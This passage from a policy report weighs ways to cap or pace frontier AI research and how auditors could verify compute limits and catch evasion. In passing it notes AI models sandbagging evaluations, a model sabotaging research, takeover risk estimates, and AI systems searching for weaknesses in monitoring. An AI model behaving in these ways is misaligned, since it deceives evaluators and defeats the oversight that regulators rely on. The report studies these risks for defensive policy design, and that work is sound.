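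METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is just below two, but it is too uncertain to establish from observed data alone whether the company met the first part of the threshold. Whether it met the second part depends on how much of the acceleration to credit to AI, which METR and Tadepalli dispute. Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current ones. The decision therefore depended on the company's own judgment. If the same threshold had tightened a cap, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for clearer evidence.

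A government could give the decision to an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would need internal data and freedom to publish its reasons. Simpler triggers would leave less to argue about. Auditors can check, for example, what share of its compute a company uses for research, though that share is a weaker indicator of how fast capabilities are growing.

### Adjusting a cap by measured capabilities

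The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities directly and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. It suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on dangerous abilities like automated AI research. Government evaluators or independent testers would need access to unreleased models. The cap would tighten if models improved too quickly for any reason, including better algorithms, which would otherwise erode it.

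The index is too imprecise for frequent adjustments to the cap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's method, so that interval covers about five months of progress. A regulator that changed the cap every month would often be reacting to noise.

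Different indices can also show progress accelerating at different times and by different amounts. Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's measure of time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October of that year. A cap tied to Epoch AI's index would have tightened earlier and by more than one tied to METR's measure.

Companies might also game the tests by training models to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the company's research for signs of such training. Private benchmarks would help against the opposite problem, training for the test, which makes the score overstate the model's ability. Sandbagging is the more likely problem because an overstated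 score would hurt a company under this rule.

Another weakness of an index-based rule is that it responds only after a capability exists, because a company has to train a model before anyone can test it. The regulator could then tighten the limit on research that uses the new model, but it could not undo the advance.

### Larger allowances for approved safety cases

felipecalerof's proposal to reward approved safety cases with a larger research allowance would make the cap depend on how well a company manages risk. In August, the AI Futures Project described a more ambitious version with no fixed compute limit. Several independent assessors would have the same access as employees and would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average and require companies to stay below a maximum.

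In the group's example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed, and regulation reduces it to about 40%. Spread across three frontier companies and 18 months, that allows each company a risk of about 1% a month. American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion for each hour of flight. The group accepts that 1% is enormously high by that standard, but thinks even this could be very hard to achieve.

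The main advantage of a risk limit over a constant share cap is that it would restrict developers most when the danger was greatest. A constant share cap adds most of its delay while AI systems are still fairly weak. A risk limit would also reward precautions that a compute cap ignores, such as withdrawing a model caught sabotaging research or choosing a less efficient design that humans can understand better.

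Much depends on the assessors. Companies would press them to find little risk, and nobody yet has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI takeover. The limit could also fail to account for safety research that pays off only after the assessment period. A government could abuse the system by finding unacceptable risk at a company it disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. A share cap treats all frontier companies alike, and the AI Futures Project thinks corruption would be easier to expose under one because breaches are clearer.

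The group's preference has since shifted, at least for the near term. In August it called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but said it would need long preparation. By December, Lifland was citing a newer post from the group whose title calls safety-case-based pacing the wrong approach "right now". Lifland was also defending compute caps against Amodei's preference for blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The August and December positions are compatible if compute caps come first and risk limits follow once assessors know how to assess the risks.

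Under all these systems, someone must have the power to change the limit, and felipecalerof sees a case both for and against creating that power early. A weak cap introduced now would be easier to accept, and officials could tighten it as evidence came in. But a government that already has this power may use it where another policy would work better. The AI Futures Project favours piloting its proposals early, partly because officials and auditors need practice.

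### Limiting pretraining loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by pretraining loss, or equivalently by perplexity, which would avoid one of the main weaknesses of compute caps (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. As Kaplan summarises the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

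A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that gave the right piece a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8.

A limit on loss does not weaken when chips or pretraining methods improve. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, it can do three times as much under a limit on FLOP but gains nothing under a limit on loss. This is why a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though they doubt it is exactly the right measure.

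Kaplan's reply, published on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, gave three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the training stage after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.902 to 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

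OpenAI's published figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If OpenAI had accepted a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, that limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrict OpenAI more now.

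The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies could change the figure without changing what a model can do, by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text containing one, because it gives that text zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the levels. A single limit for all companies would therefore require them to use the same test.

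The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's post as saying that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A loss limit would therefore create its own overhang, because companies that reached the milestone could apply several years of pretraining improvements at once.

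Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a loss limit would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of the base model behind each one, then fitted a line that predicted capability scores from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. The result was similar for perplexity measured on code, web pages or other text.

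If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Supporters of pacing would still find that worthwhile, but the effect might be smaller. The estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would move staff and compute to the later stage, and progress there might speed up.

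Kaplan's objection applies equally to a compute cap that counts only pretraining. It is much weaker against a cap on all research compute, because reinforcement learning needs chips too. A loss limit and a research compute cap therefore complement each other. The loss limit still holds when pretraining becomes more efficient, and the research cap covers the training that the loss limit ignores. Neither restricts efficiency gains in reinforcement learning.

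Loss could also help a regulator decide when to lower a compute cap. If companies disclosed each model's loss and training FLOP, the regulator could estimate how much less compute each new method needed to reach the same loss, and so how quickly the cap was becoming less effective. Anthropic has published its loss curve but only a rough upper bound on the compute behind most of its 2026 models. According to oaoage, the company wants to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

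### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit that doesn't require setting an amount of compute. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is an early trial of the idea.

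The waiting period is set in days, so better chips and algorithms do not weaken it. Its effect grows as progress accelerates, because companies would give up more research progress during each 90-day wait. The end of a waiting period would also free up much less than the end of a compute cap, because the company would gain only the use of its latest model.

The proposed wait is probably too short to do much on its own. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls the longer estimate generous because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities",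 so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

An agency could lengthen the period, but enforcing it would still require records of how companies use their compute. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research requires such records, since a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

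## How can each cap be checked, and where can it be evaded?

Auditors checking a compute cap must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see. Lifland treats these as separate tasks. A holding cap depends mainly on finding and counting all the chips, while a usage cap depends on both tasks.

A developer could evade a cap by keeping undeclared hardware, having work done on other companies' compute, or mislabelling research as something else. All three could work against a usage cap, but mislabelling wouldn't help against a cap on the compute a developer holds.

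### Counting the chips

Inspectors have several ways to find out how much hardware a developer holds, and each leaves gaps.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Later transfers, and older chips with poor records |
| Registry of chip locations | Where each registered chip should be | Chips that nobody registered |
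| Site inspections | The number and type of chips in a building | Sites the inspectors don't know about |
| Electricity records | How much power a site draws | What the power is for |
| Satellite images | Large buildings with unusual cooling | Small sites, and who uses the chips |
| Cloud contracts | How much capacity a developer rents | Undisclosed arrangements, and how much of the capacity is in use |

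Sales records and registries work best for new chips. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production, and seven would keep a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be technically sufficient because few factories can make these chips, and governments could still halt production if tracking failed.

Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has located the facilities that house only about 15% of them, or roughly 3 million. It searched only for large sites, so a government could probably find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million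 unaccounted for. On that estimate, a hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips.

Cloud contracts should show how much compute a developer rents, but the public often can't see them. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing to sell shares doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By 3 November, Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from them, though Strauss and O'Reilly think disclosure rules require it. A regulator enforcing a cap would need the power to demand such contracts from both developers and cloud providers.

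Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The 10,000-chip figure is based on this one test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

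Electricity records can also reveal large sites, since data centres draw nearly constant power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 large mining sites. Power readings are more useful once inspectors know that a site is a data centre, because they can then compare its electricity use with the number of chips its owner has declared.

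### How much could hidden hardware matter?

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

A hidden site of this size matters more when the cap is smaller. Under the earlier example of a cap at 200,000 H100-equivalents, it would put a developer 5% to 50% over the limit. For a developer that legally holds a million, the excess would be only 1% to 10%.

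The same hidden site would weaken a usage cap more, because the developer could use all of it for research. If research were capped at 15% of a developer's compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 for research. A hidden site with another 10,000 would increase its research compute by 7%, and one with another 100,000 would increase it by 67%.

Lower limits are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites can't find clusters that small, so enforcement would depend mostly on informants and on tracing chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits fall, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does. Enforcement will therefore get harder if regulators lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

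### The disclosure scheme, step by step

A usage cap requires records of what the chips were doing. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, including how many GPU-hours it took, which type of chip it used and when it ran. For a research job, the log would also identify the person responsible, the code and the datasets. For inference, it would record the account, the model and the amount of text processed.

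The log would also record how jobs are connected. If an AI agent launched an experiment, the experiment's entry would link to the agent. The entry for a customer's conversation would show whether the company later trained on it. An auditor could then follow a chain of automated research through thousands of jobs, which would be almost impossible with only a list of GPU-hours.

The log would normally include transcripts of conversations with the models. But some customers have agreements that stop the company from keeping their data, so auditors couldn't read those conversations to check that the work was for a customer. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as payments.

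The company would next convert the hours on different chips into one unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle. Auditors should check that estimate closely, because a company could overstate it to hide work it left out of the log.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Leicht worries about how much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027, and publishing every two weeks would shorten that gap.

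Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. They would then move it as soon as possible to a document where false statements carry real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. An independent auditor would verify each disclosure.

Legal liability would encourage honesty inside the company as well. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who might be held liable for a false disclosure would want to check the figures themselves. Executives could still lie, or employees could hide work from them.

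### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this is their own estimate, not a trial result.

Their summary of the estimate doesn't specify whether the 6% error is a share of the company's total compute or of its reported research compute. The table shows what each reading would mean for a company that reports exactly 15% and uses the whole error in its own favour. The speeds and delays come from the earlier worked example, in which research starts at 66% of a fleet that quadruples every year.

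| Error | Largest true share for research | Research speed at the start | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.51 | 13 months |
| 6% of reported research compute | 15.9% | 0.53 | 12 months |
| 6% of total compute | 21% | 0.60 | 10 months |

An error of 6% of reported research compute would hardly matter. But if the error is 6% of total compute, the company could use 40% more compute for research than the cap allows. The cap would still cut research compute by at least 68%, instead of the intended 77%.

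To ensure that true research compute stayed below 15% of the total, a regulator could cap reported research compute at 9%. But this would cut an honest company's intended research allowance by 40%, while a company that underreported could still use the full 15%.

The same error would be more serious for a stricter cap. The AI Futures Project's August proposal leaves only 5% of a company's compute outside its two minimums. An error of 6% of total compute would allow 11%, more than twice the limit. A government considering a cap this low would need better verification than Dean and Larsen expect, or would have to accept that much of the restriction might be unenforceable.

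### Are limits on compute easy to game?

Leicht doubts that companies would obey the spirit of limits like these. Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht would add safety standards that companies must meet before developing AI further, and limits on how fast AI may progress.

One reply is that companies already do some of the necessary accounting. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic divided its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 between research and development and serving customers. Most went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

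That division was made for investors and doesn't separate safety work from capability work, so it is closer to what a regulator would need to check a minimum share for customers than a maximum share for capability work. But it shows that a large AI company can produce such figures for its whole business and is willing to put them in a document that carries legal risk if they are wrong.

The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though the group would still prefer to have auditors too. Whistleblowers are most useful when a violation requires many people, such as when a company disguises a large research programme as customer service. They may become less useful as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer employees will need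 to know what each project is for.

An auditor can check the company's logs against a count of its hardware without relying on anyone to speak up. Over two weeks, the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips provides 33.6 million GPU-hours. Suppose the logs account for 28 million and the company estimates that its chips were idle for another 2.4 million. That leaves 3.2 million hours unexplained, nearly two thirds of what a 15% cap would allow for research, so the auditor would have good reason to ask about them.

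The hardware total also limits how much the company can mislabel. If payments and usage records confirm that customers used 60% of the hours, and power readings confirm that 7% were idle, research can have used at most 33%, whatever the company calls its projects. The auditor would still have to examine the work in that 33% to find out whether research stayed below 15%, but would have much less to examine.

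This check works only if the hardware count is complete. Lifland therefore thinks auditors need to verify both the company's total compute and how it divides that compute, even under most proposals that focus on safeguards instead of caps. A regulator enforcing a usage cap must still count all the company's hardware, as it would under a holding cap, but it doesn't have to limit the total.

Compute from outside the company is still hard to track because it never appears in the company's own hardware total. Auditors could look for it in cloud contracts, payments for AI services, and the origins of the company's training data. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest against figures that companies report themselves, and weaker if auditors can see the logs, the hardware and the company's accounts. Even then, companies would have some room to game the limit by classifying capability research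 as other work.

### Checking a rival country's data centres

Two rival governments would have less reason to trust company records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers the hardest case, in which both countries have the world's best hackers and one may be trying to deceive the other. It argues that broad figures, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, wouldn't be enough to rule out secret AI development. Inspectors would need evidence about each job, in a form that nobody could pass off as evidence of a different job, and a way to detect hidden jobs.

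Traffic between servers is one source of such evidence. Training a large model requires many servers to exchange large amounts of data, often throughout the run, whereas answering a customer's question usually involves only a few chips. A device on the network cables could therefore help inspectors tell large training runs from customer service without reading the data. It would be less useful for spotting AI-driven research, because agents writing code produce much the same traffic as customers.

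Inspectors could also use electricity measurements to check what a chip is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current flowing into a chip matches a reference recording for the job its operator has declared. The check can fail if the reference recording is corrupt, so inspectors would need a trustworthy way to obtain it.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared jobs and compare the results. Three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include this check. Rerunning a job gives direct evidence that it produced the declared result, but it can't reveal work that the operator never declared.

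Governments could restrict what chips can do instead of monitoring how they are used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two general ways to verify compute, changing chip design and controlling where hardware goes. Five of the eight proposals would limit the speed of chips' connections or add delay to them. Chips with slow enough connections can still run many models but are poorly suited to large training runs.

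Restricting hardware to inference in this way would work better for a limit on training than for a limit on AI-driven research, because AI models doing research could still run on the hardware and do some of the smaller experiments. A government that wanted to limit this research would still have to find out what the models were doing.

### How ready are these methods?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could already verify a joint slowdown. Inspectors would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Combined with digital records, these inspections could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

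David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is more cautious in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judging that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would matter because they would allow the data centres to restart.

The two articles mostly disagree about how much disruption governments would accept. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is switched off, and with enough access they can probably catch a very large training run. It is much harder to prove to a rival country that a data centre serving millions of customers uses no more than 15% of its compute for research. Neither article shows that anyone can do that today.

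Research papers also describe the technical methods as unfinished. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control a known site with constant physical access, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs, if they could shut the site down when doubts remained. But older chips may lack the necessary security features, and it is unclear whether external devices could monitor all of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, presents what it calls a first, high-level design and invites experts to look for weaknesses on paper before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

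In August 2026, IFP recommended that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with companies to build and test verification tools. The plan includes shared hardware for experiments, prizes, and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. These steps are reasonable, but until someone has built such a data centre and experts have tried to cheat in it, estimates of how reliable these methods would be will remain mostly guesses.

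### Domestic and international enforcement

Enforcement is easier within one country because the government can legally demand companies' contracts and logs, question their employees, and punish executives who lie. It also doesn't need to prove compliance to anyone else, so its auditors can look at commercial secrets that a company would never show a foreign inspector. This makes a scheme like Dean and Larsen's much more plausible within one country than between countries.

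Under an international agreement, a government might help its companies cheat. Courts and whistleblower laws would then offer little protection, and other countries would need evidence they could collect for themselves. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without those countries' cooperation. It also recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures that both sides could accept.

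Domestic audits could still help start an international agreement. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States slow its own development and offer China a reciprocal audit. Each country would have to show both that its companies were obeying the rules and that its auditors were doing their job. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement, and a domestic scheme alone wouldn't solve that problem.

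The United States may be able to tolerate some cheating because, on Parrack's estimate, it has nine times as much AI compute as China. If American developers used only 15% of their compute for research, that would equal about 1.35 times China's entire supply, so China would have less research compute even if it secretly put everything it had into research. But this comparison treats each country as a single developer. Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. The margin would also shrink if export controls failed.

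International enforcement may also have to work much faster than domestic enforcement. A disclosure every two weeks could be adequate for a domestic regulator, which can fine a company or order it to stop. Forethought warns that even a few days might be too long to detect a violation of a US-China agreement, because an intelligence explosion could be under way or already over by then. The country breaking the agreement might also have time to copy its models and research elsewhere before anyone could disable its data centres. Forethought doubts that monitoring would be reliable against a country that could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping with such searches.
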